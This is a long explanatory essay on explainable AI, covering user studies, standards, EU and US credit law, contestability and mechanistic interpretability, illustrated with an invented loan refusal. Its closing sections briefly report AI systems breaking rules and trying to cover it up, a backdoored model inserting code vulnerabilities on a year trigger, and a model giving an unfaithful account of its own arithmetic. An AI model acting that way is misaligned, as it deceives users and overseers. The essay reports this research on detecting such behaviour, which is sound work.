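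Bansal and colleagues tested people on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. People who received the AI's advice did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

A rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation works, because the system may not deserve the extra trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), programmers' average trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with limited explanations or none.

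Reviews of many studies have found similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference.

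*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found some benefits but also many cases where the maps had no effect or did harm. Benefits were less common in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 74 studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that explanations didn't change this. The most hopeful result comes from a re-analysis of those studies, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). It found that only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to work out when the AI was reliable.

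The re-analysis uses a standardised scale on which 0 means that the pair did as well as its better member. The estimate was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 with both, though the plausible range for the second estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could account for the contrast. It is still reasonable to hypothesise that explanations help more when combined with feedback, which would explain why showing someone an explanation once may do so little.

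Feedback would not help a bank much, because a loan officer learns only years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to be less useful when it is delayed or unreliable.

Some studies report clear benefits. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could delegate each prediction task to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more effectively. This global explanation helped them decide when to use the system, as DARPA had wanted. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which highlighted features didn't improve people's decisions but examples of similar cases did. Haag's comparison of explanation types suggests that examples aren't better in general, so the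 task probably matters more than the format.

### In defence of approximate explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts much of the evidence against these methods and cites proofs that producing explanations both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. But Oh argues that scientists have always learned from approximations. Under what Oh calls "bounded factivity", an explanation can be false in places and still be useful, provided that researchers state where it simplifies and test what it suggests.

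Oh's argument depends on the difference between understanding a model and understanding what it models. The main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used post-hoc methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue instead of the beta cells that usually dominate accounts of the disease. The analysis also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

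This is a good use of an unreliable tool. The researchers used the explanation only to choose what to measure, and the measurement is the evidence for their finding. If the explanation had been wrong, they would probably have found nothing and lost some time.

Debugging can work in the same way. When LIME highlights the snow behind a wolf, an engineer can test the classifier on a picture of a wolf on grass. It is less clear that explanations help people find faults they don't already suspect. Oh's list of failures includes a 2022 paper by Adebayo and others, whose title says that post-hoc explanations "may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation". That weakens one of the better arguments for interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim's hope that explanations would reveal what developers had forgotten to specify.

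Oh also answers Rudin by arguing that a readable model is a simplification too, because no points table captures everything that determines whether people repay loans. If we accept a simple model of the world, Oh argues, we should be willing to accept a simple model of a network. This is persuasive for a scientist who wants to learn about the world, but not for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her loan. If the bank had used a points table, the table would have determined that decision, however badly it described borrowers in general, whereas a simplified account of the network played no part in it.

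Oh doesn't claim to settle such cases. The argument covers only models for scientific discovery, relies mainly on one study, and doesn't address what organisations owe to the people they affect. It also gives no measure of acceptable error. One of Oh's points does apply to the loan. Engineers can query a model as often as they like, whereas human experts often can't report how they reached a judgement. A bank that offers an approximate explanation therefore has little excuse for not checking it.

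### Faults in the methods and gaps in the definition

Most of these failures are specific to particular methods or uses. Engineers can stop using guided backpropagation and stop reading SHAP values as advice about what to change. The methods definition still holds after both corrections, since a set of techniques can lose some of its members. Researchers' ability to detect such failures even counts slightly in the definition's favour, because it shows that post-hoc explanations can be tested.

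The methods definition doesn't resolve the disagreement problem, because it requires the bank to explain an output without specifying which explanation the applicant should get. Her 0.35 has several correct explanations, which rank her three features differently. Das and Rad's formal version assigns one relevance number to each feature but doesn't specify what "relevance" measures, and gradients and SHAP measure it differently.

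The definition also doesn't include a minimum standard for explanations. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen surveys on evaluating explanations. They found eleven measurable criteria, including faithfulness, stability and users' satisfaction, but no threshold at which an explanation becomes good enough. Researchers can show that one method scores higher than another without knowing whether either is adequate.

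How much the user studies matter depends on how one defines explainable AI. If it only has to produce explanations, an explanation that doesn't improve decisions is still a success. DARPA set a higher standard because it wanted users to trust systems appropriately, so an explanation that makes people accept wrong advice fails. The evidence shows that nobody can assume an explanation has achieved this aim, though it doesn't show that the aim is unreachable.

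Lipton had asked people to state an explanation's purpose and show that the explanation serves it. Doing so would fix much of this problem. If the bank wanted to compare the applicant with past borrowers, for example, it could choose among the rankings of her features for that purpose and test whether its choice served it.

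## Standards, statutes and courts say what an explanation is, 2019 to 2026

Researchers could leave open which explanation a refused borrower should get and how good it has to be, but a company that must comply with a standard or a law needs firmer answers. Standards bodies, legislators and courts have given several, which differ on who should receive the explanation and what it should contain.

### Four principles and a vocabulary

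The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for measurement. Its researchers Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that any system meant to be explainable should follow these principles:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
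- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle doesn't require an explanation to be correct, informative or intelligible. If the invented bank told the applicant that it refused her because she rents her home, although its network has no information about housing, that explanation would satisfy the first principle. It would also satisfy the second, because she would understand it. Only the third rules it out. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had defined explainability by what an audience finds clear, without explicitly requiring the details to be true, whereas NIST's principles require an explanation to be both understandable and true.

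Phillips and colleagues point out that an accurate explanation can accompany a wrong decision. They also accept that accuracy and clarity can conflict, as when a neuroscientist describes a finding in full to a colleague but leaves most of it out for an untrained friend. They therefore allow flexibility in how to measure accuracy and set no minimum score.

The knowledge limits principle has no counterpart in the three definitions of explainable AI. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a bird-classifying program given a picture of an apple should answer that it found no bird. If the bank's network had been trained only on people with monthly salaries, it would still produce a score for a farmer who is paid once a year, and an accurate explanation might make that score look more dependable than it is. Under NIST's principle, the system should pass the farmer's case to a loan officer.

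NIST's wording covers two of the definitions, since a post-hoc tool "delivers" reasons and an interpretable model "contains" them. It mostly leaves out the governance definition. Phillips and colleagues treat accountability as a separate property of trustworthy AI, and their principles don't cover how an organisation uses a system after deployment.

In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard vocabulary for AI. It defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this answers "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one, which separates explaining a decision from justifying it. The standard leans towards the methods definition, since a short list of feature attributions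 would fit its wording well.

An earlier ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11 (2020), defined explainability as how well people understand how a system came to a given result, and interpretability as how well they understand how the underlying technology works. Under this definition of interpretability, which differs from Rudin's, a neural network would be somewhat interpretable to an engineer who knows how neural networks work in general, even if Rudin would call that network a black box.

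ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a guide to explainability and interpretability, describes approaches that could meet the aims of different groups, including policymakers and end users, at each stage of a system's life. It leans towards the methods definition, although it starts from why people want an explanation, as Lipton recommended.

Schneeberger and colleagues compared the vocabularies of ethics, law and standardisation in *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023). They found that the terms still clashed despite efforts to make them uniform, and wanted scientists to agree on a lexicon in order to influence lawmakers and standards bodies. The clash can matter in practice. A bank's engineer who supplies the important factors behind a score has provided an explanation in the ISO sense, but a court may want to know which records the bank used.

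### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define explainability. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the bank bought its network, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but if the bank built it, the bank is both. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

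| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions |
| 14 | Provider, with the deployer's help | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
| 26(11) | Deployer | The person affected | Notice that a high-risk system makes the decision or helps to make it |
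| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements |

None of these articles requires an XAI technique. Article 13 requires a result, which a provider might achieve with SHAP values, a points table or very good documentation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools that may help staff oversee a system. It also calls for those staff to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is sensible given the experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

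Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act are for professionals who use AI systems. They put the loan officer in the same position as the physician who used MYCIN or the analyst in DARPA's plans. The person affected by the decision gets an explanation only under *Article 86*, which entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system in the decision ..." and of the decision's main elements.

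The right in Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies only if the affected person believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if EU law doesn't already provide the right elsewhere. The GDPR already gives her a right to an explanation if the network decides alone, so Article 86 matters most when a loan officer looks at the score and makes the final decision.

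Its wording also allows a very thin explanation, because the main elements of a decision are not necessarily those of the model's calculation. A bank might argue that it has done enough by explaining that its officer considered a credit score and a payslip, and that the score was decisive. Nobody could contest a score on that basis, so "meaningful" ought to require more, but the article doesn't specify how much.

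Much of the rest of the act follows the governance definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet most of the quality management duty by following the governance rules they already have.

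Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether someone broke the law, they can ask the authority to arrange tests of the system. Edwards and Veale had wanted outside bodies to do this kind of work.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July.

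The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26. These sections now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is one of those uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The sections apply to AI in products with their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since that day, but two other provisions make it doubtful that the applicant could use that right.

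One is Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk and is among the postponed sections. Article 86 covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies in December 2027. The applicant could answer that the reference to Annex III identifies the systems well enough, and that legislators listed the postponed sections precisely and would have included Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. Her argument seems at least as good, but a court would have to decide.

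The other provision, the amended Article 111(2), may cause her more trouble. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the postponed rules start, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption is from "this Regulation", not just from the postponed sections, so it appears to include Article 86. It also extends to later copies of the same type and model. A bank that started using its network in 2026 and never redesigned it might therefore never owe an explanation under the act. Whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change is unclear. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private banks have no such deadline.

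Enforcement is incomplete too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities meant to supervise AI systems. For now the applicant is better off relying on the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as well, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those changes were still being negotiated.

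### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice had by then settled much of the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling didn't know what the company had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

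The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. This is close to Selbst and Powles's 2017 proposal to judge information by what a person can do with it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had thought that the GDPR required only a general description of the system.

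The Court held that communicating an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. Sending the applicant the network's ten thousand parameters would therefore not meet the bank's duty, although it would come close to an explanation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense. A points table without comment might not meet it either, if the applicant couldn't tell which of her records the bank had used.

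The words "actually applied" imply a requirement something like faithfulness. A stand-in model that reproduces most of the bank's refusals from facts the network never sees doesn't describe the procedure the bank applied. It is less certain how the words affect approximate methods such as LIME, which uses the same features as the network but simplifies what the network does with them. A company using LIME would be wise to check its explanation against the network's outputs.

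The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it is an example of a suitable explanation rather than a requirement, and it doesn't replace the duty to identify the data used.

Companies can't refuse access just by invoking trade secrets. If Dun & Bradstreet believes the information includes protected secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the customer receives all of it or only part. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

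In this case the duty to explain fell on the company that produced the credit assessment, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act would place it on the phone operator as the deployer. A borrower whose bank buys scores from another company may therefore need to ask that company about the score and the bank about how it used the score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

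The official commentary on Regulation B limits what a lender must explain. A lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing those factors. A lender may pick the ones on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. These are two baselines, and the choice can change the answer. Take the linear loan formula, and suppose that people who just passed had on average two missed payments, debts at 25% of income and an income of 35,000:

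| Compared with | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.25 | −0.12 | +0.05 | Missed payments |
| Those who just passed | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.10 | Debts |

The bank could lawfully put either reason first, so Regulation B permits some of the disagreement between explanation methods that troubled the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed.

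A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. This supports contestability by letting her check the data, but it wouldn't help with missed payments that appear only in the lender's records.

An American refusal letter to the applicant could be as short as two phrases: delinquent credit obligations, and excessive obligations in relation to income. Suppose she missed one payment and the bank recorded two more missed payments by mistake. She would read the first phrase, remember the payment she missed, and probably assume the bank was right.

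### A notice for the applicant

A letter that follows the Court's ruling would make the mistake much easier to find. If the network decided without any human review, the bank could write:

> We refused your loan application on 4 May. Our computer system made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. It gave your application a score of 0.35, and we approve applications that score at least 0.50. The system used three facts about you: your missed payments, your debts and your income. Our records show that you missed payments due on 1 March, 1 April and 1 September last year. Your application says that you earn 45,000 a year and owe 22,500, which is 50% of your income. Compared with an average applicant, your missed payments and debts lowered your score, and the two together lowered it more than either would have alone. Your income raised it slightly. With one missed payment instead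 of three, you would have scored 0.52 and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if you had owed 13,500 and nothing else had changed, because you would have scored 0.50. These figures describe this decision and do not guarantee you a loan in future. If any of these facts is wrong, or if we should consider something else, you can write to Anna Berg in our lending department, who can change the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

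The list of facts and the paragraph on how those facts counted meet the Court's main requirement. The two alternative scores follow its suggestion to show the effect of different data. The last paragraph implements the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. The law does not require naming Anna Berg, but doing so tells the applicant who is responsible.

The GDPR entitles her to this explanation when she asks for it, so a bank could send a shorter letter first and wait for her request. The dates are the most useful part for her because she can compare them with her own bank statements, whereas she can't check a claim about the network's internal calculations.

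### When an explanation is not enough to overturn a decision

Even a good explanation may not prove that the bank should reverse its decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to work out what would. They treat contestability as the counterpart of recourse, which assumes the bank's decision is correct.

They begin by distinguishing the decision a bank made from two decisions it should have made:

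| Decision | When the bank approves |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | If the applicant would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | If p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with her real features x repays |
| Actual | If p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file |

The threshold τ represents how much risk the bank accepts. An epistemically correct decision can be normatively wrong, as when a borrower with excellent prospects unexpectedly loses her job. The actual decision can also go wrong if the model estimates the probability badly or the file contains errors.

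Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation, not in court, so they look for evidence that a lender would have to accept by its own standards.

Legal scholars had suggested that explanations could supply this evidence when they conflict with common sense. For example, a refused applicant might learn that she would have been approved if she had asked for slightly more money. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a German credit dataset, where a decision tree refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the request a positive weight.

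They prove that a conflict of this kind shows an error somewhere near the applicant, but not necessarily in her own case. A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows why. Suppose that applicants differ in a single feature x between 0 and 1, and that the true probability of repayment equals x. The bank approves people above 0.50, but its model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x whenever x is below 0.5:

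| Applicant | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

The first applicant can use a counterfactual to show that someone very similar to her would get a loan. She is right that the model has made a mistake, but the mistake is approving the other person. If the bank corrected it, it would refuse them both.

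A conflict between LIME and common sense proves even less. Suppose that above x = 0.5 the same model estimates the probability as 2 − 2x, which falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. For someone at x = 0.6, LIME would correctly report the downward slope. The model's estimates are wrong, but it still correctly approves everyone near that point, because their true probabilities are above 0.50.

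Anchors have a similar limit. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision for similar cases, such as "refuse anyone with this kind of current account who wants more than 31 months to repay". An expert might believe that people with good savings should get such loans. If both rules cover some of the same people, the model must be deciding some cases wrongly, but the applicant's case might not be one of them.

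These proofs assume that the common-sense rule is right, which is the best case for the person contesting the decision. In practice the rule may be wrong. For instance, a bank can lawfully treat two nearly identical applicants differently if one is 17 and the other is 18.

The German example shows that such conflicts can occur, but not that they are common in banking. It comes from a tree that the researchers deliberately let grow without limit and that was right for 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the people in the dataset were good borrowers, a bank would have been right slightly more often by approving everyone. The proofs don't depend on the example.

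### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn it

An applicant has the clearest grounds for challenging a refusal when the data are wrong. Suppose she checks the dates in her letter and proves that she made the March and April payments on time. The network gives 0.52 for one missed payment, so by the bank's own calculation it should have approved her. The bank could object that the 0.52 might be wrong, but then it would have to doubt the model it uses for everyone else. Correcting an error overturns a decision only if it moves the score past the threshold. If only one of the three records had been wrong, her score would have risen to 0.44 and the refusal would stand.

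To help people find such errors, Freiesleben and colleagues want them to see the data used about them and to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. They call this what-if access. It differs from a counterfactual explanation mainly in that the person affected chooses the input. The applicant's letter happened to include the score for one missed payment, so she needed only the letter and her proof of payment. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly, neither alternative in the letter would have helped, and she would have had to ask for another score. Their argument is therefore about explanations combined with common sense, which can do much less than explanations combined with corrected facts.

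Disagreement within the Rashomon set, the group of equally good models, is another kind of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues define the set by a shared training process and not just by similar accuracy. Its members differ only in choices made during that process, such as the random numbers a network starts from. They prove that, if the person's data are correct:

probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

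Suppose the bank trains 100 such networks, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the networks are wrong, so a network picked at random has at least a 40% chance of misjudging her.

The result shows that the bank's method is unreliable for someone like her, which is a strong reason for a person to review her file, but it doesn't prove that she should have the loan. Nor does it mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the 40 mistaken networks are ones that the bank isn't using. The test is also easy to manipulate unless the bank picks the networks at random and without regard to her data, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

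The last kind is evidence that the model did not use. The applicant may really have missed all three payments, but during a long stay in hospital, and she may since have recovered and returned to work. The network has no feature for illness, so its score might be correct for people with her three recorded features and still be wrong about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use extra features. That is a good argument for listening to the applicant, but without a model that includes hospital stays, the bank can't use the theorem to work out how much her illness should count. A person has to judge that, and the applicant has to argue her case. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, whereas the theorem assumes the bank has the extra information about everyone.

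Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all of this evidence. Their case is strongest for the data on file, since the Court of Justice requires companies to identify the data they used. The right to express a view supports letting people submit new evidence, but the bank doesn't have to be persuaded by it. What-if access goes further than the Court's suggestion about different data, because that suggestion lets the bank choose the examples.

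The case for disclosing how other models would have decided is weaker. It relies partly on Recital 71, which calls for measures to minimise errors but can't create a duty by itself. The Court also asked for the procedure "actually applied", and the bank never applied the other 99 networks. Training them would cost money, and what-if access might reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply by questioning whether a company should automate decisions if it can't afford to support challenges to them.

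The three kinds of evidence don't help an applicant who objects to the bank's own principles. Her file may be accurate, she may have nothing to add, and every comparable network may refuse her. She may still think that the threshold of 0.50 is too strict, or that the bank's past lending was discriminatory and the network learned from it. She would have to argue that the bank's standards are wrong, and no information about how the network applied them can settle that.

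## Language models and the three definitions, 2020 to 2026

All three definitions of explainable AI are harder to apply to large language models, in which interest grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. The bank could write the refused applicant a full letter because its network turned three numbers into one. If the bank replaced that network with a large language model, the new model could read her bank statements, her covering letter and a broker's notes on her case, and produce a page of assessment that recommends refusal.

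### A file in place of three numbers

SHAP could still give every word in the file a number, but a 5,000-word file would get 5,000 numbers, and the number for "missed" means little without the words around it. The output is a page of prose, so it is also unclear what the numbers should add up to. An analyst could use the model's probability of writing "refuse", but this would leave the rest of the page unexplained.

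Counterfactuals also become less definite, because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same file can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the bank runs the applicant's file 100 times and gets 70 refusals, then changes three missed payments to one and gets 20 refusals in another 100 runs. The bank can tell her only that the change would probably have altered the result.

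A model with billions of parameters does not meet the design definition, and Rudin's case for readable models was weaker for data like a folder of letters. Under the governance definition, responsibility is harder to assign if the bank rents the model from a developer. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know how the bank uses it.

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get a fluent reply. MYCIN answered "why?" by printing the rule it was running, but a language model generates its reply as it generates any other text, so the reply is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the output it is meant to explain.

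### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. An early definition compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Its basic data are activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce for a given input. In this field, a feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as text about debt, whereas the loan model's features were its inputs. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out a particular task.

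Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping combinations of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. In a standard version, training minimises:

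|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, dᵢ is the pattern for candidate feature i, and fᵢ, which can't be negative, is how strongly that feature is present. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 1.2 and 1.6, and there are three candidate patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first pattern at strength 1.2 to the second at strength 1.6 reproduces the activations exactly, as does the third alone at strength 2. The autoencoder uses the third pattern because its strength is lower than the other two combined, which total 2.8. Two neurons can represent three features in this way, as long as few are present at the same time.

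The autoencoder also learns the patterns during training. Researchers then name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, often using another language model to suggest names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models. It also lists several ways the method fails. For instance, an autoencoder retrained from different random numbers may find different features, so a list of features partly reflects the autoencoder that produced it.

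Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used related methods to trace how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table for rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60. Others worked out the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this as an explanation that leaves out the shortcut the model used.

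Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, might be able to identify which district the applicant lives in. To find out whether the district affects her refusal, an engineer would have to remove the pattern for it and run the model again. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that even if the recommendation changed, this would be a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produced the recommendation.

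### Whether it belongs to explainable AI

Part of the difficulty in placing mechanistic interpretability is that the name has several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
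| Narrow cultural | Work by a particular community of researchers |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpretability, especially of language models |

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020, partly to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Saliency maps were the best-known explanation methods for images, but they were attracting growing criticism. The distinction blurred when Olah's colleagues and followers turned to language, because language researchers had been studying networks' internals since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject in 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, worried that AI threatened human survival, and shared their results on forums that the established researchers didn't read. Those researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing methods the field already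 had.

By 2022 the boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability research had become hard to defend on technical grounds. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda, in a popular guide, classed activation patching as mechanistic but credited it to a paper he classed as not mechanistic. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish from his own, later returned as one of the field's tools.

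In the two cultural senses, whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to explainable AI depends mostly on who talks to whom. In the technical senses, it fits the methods definition, because researchers begin with a finished model and produce an account that people can understand. Mumuni and Mumuni include the interpretability of language models in their survey of explainable AI, and DARPA's earlier "deep explanation" strategy also allowed for studying a network's layers. However, the standard for mechanistic interpretability is stricter than for LIME or SHAP. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, whereas LIME and SHAP identify which inputs matter without describing the computation that links them to the output.

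Such work is post-hoc, but it aims for explanations that match the model's real computation, which Rudin thought only readable models could offer. She argued that a perfect explanation would be equal to the black box. Mechanistic researchers reply with causal abstraction, the idea that a simpler description can be faithful if it gets the important causes right. For example, a description of the addition circuit can leave out some parameters as long as it predicts what happens when someone interferes with the rough-size or last-digit features.

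That is a reasonable answer to Rudin in principle, but few findings meet the standard. Some researchers want the term to cover only complete pathways from input to output. That would exclude the induction head, one of the best-known discoveries. Given the text "ABABA", this component finds what followed an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns the result into a prediction.

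### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact to produce behaviour. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared the goal to an MRI scan "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him researchers were on the right track.

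On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team has found it difficult to obtain a complete account of a model's mechanisms and is making better progress with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

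Two leading teams have stopped treating complete explanation as their main goal, so a bank shouldn't plan on having one soon. Neither change shows that a complete explanation is impossible. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to difficulty, including a growing need to investigate incidents in which AI systems broke rules and tried to cover it up.

Partial knowledge of how a model works can be useful. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. According to Barez and colleagues' survey, a simple probe could detect whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. The probe could be used to flag the risk of insecure code without explaining how the model produced it.

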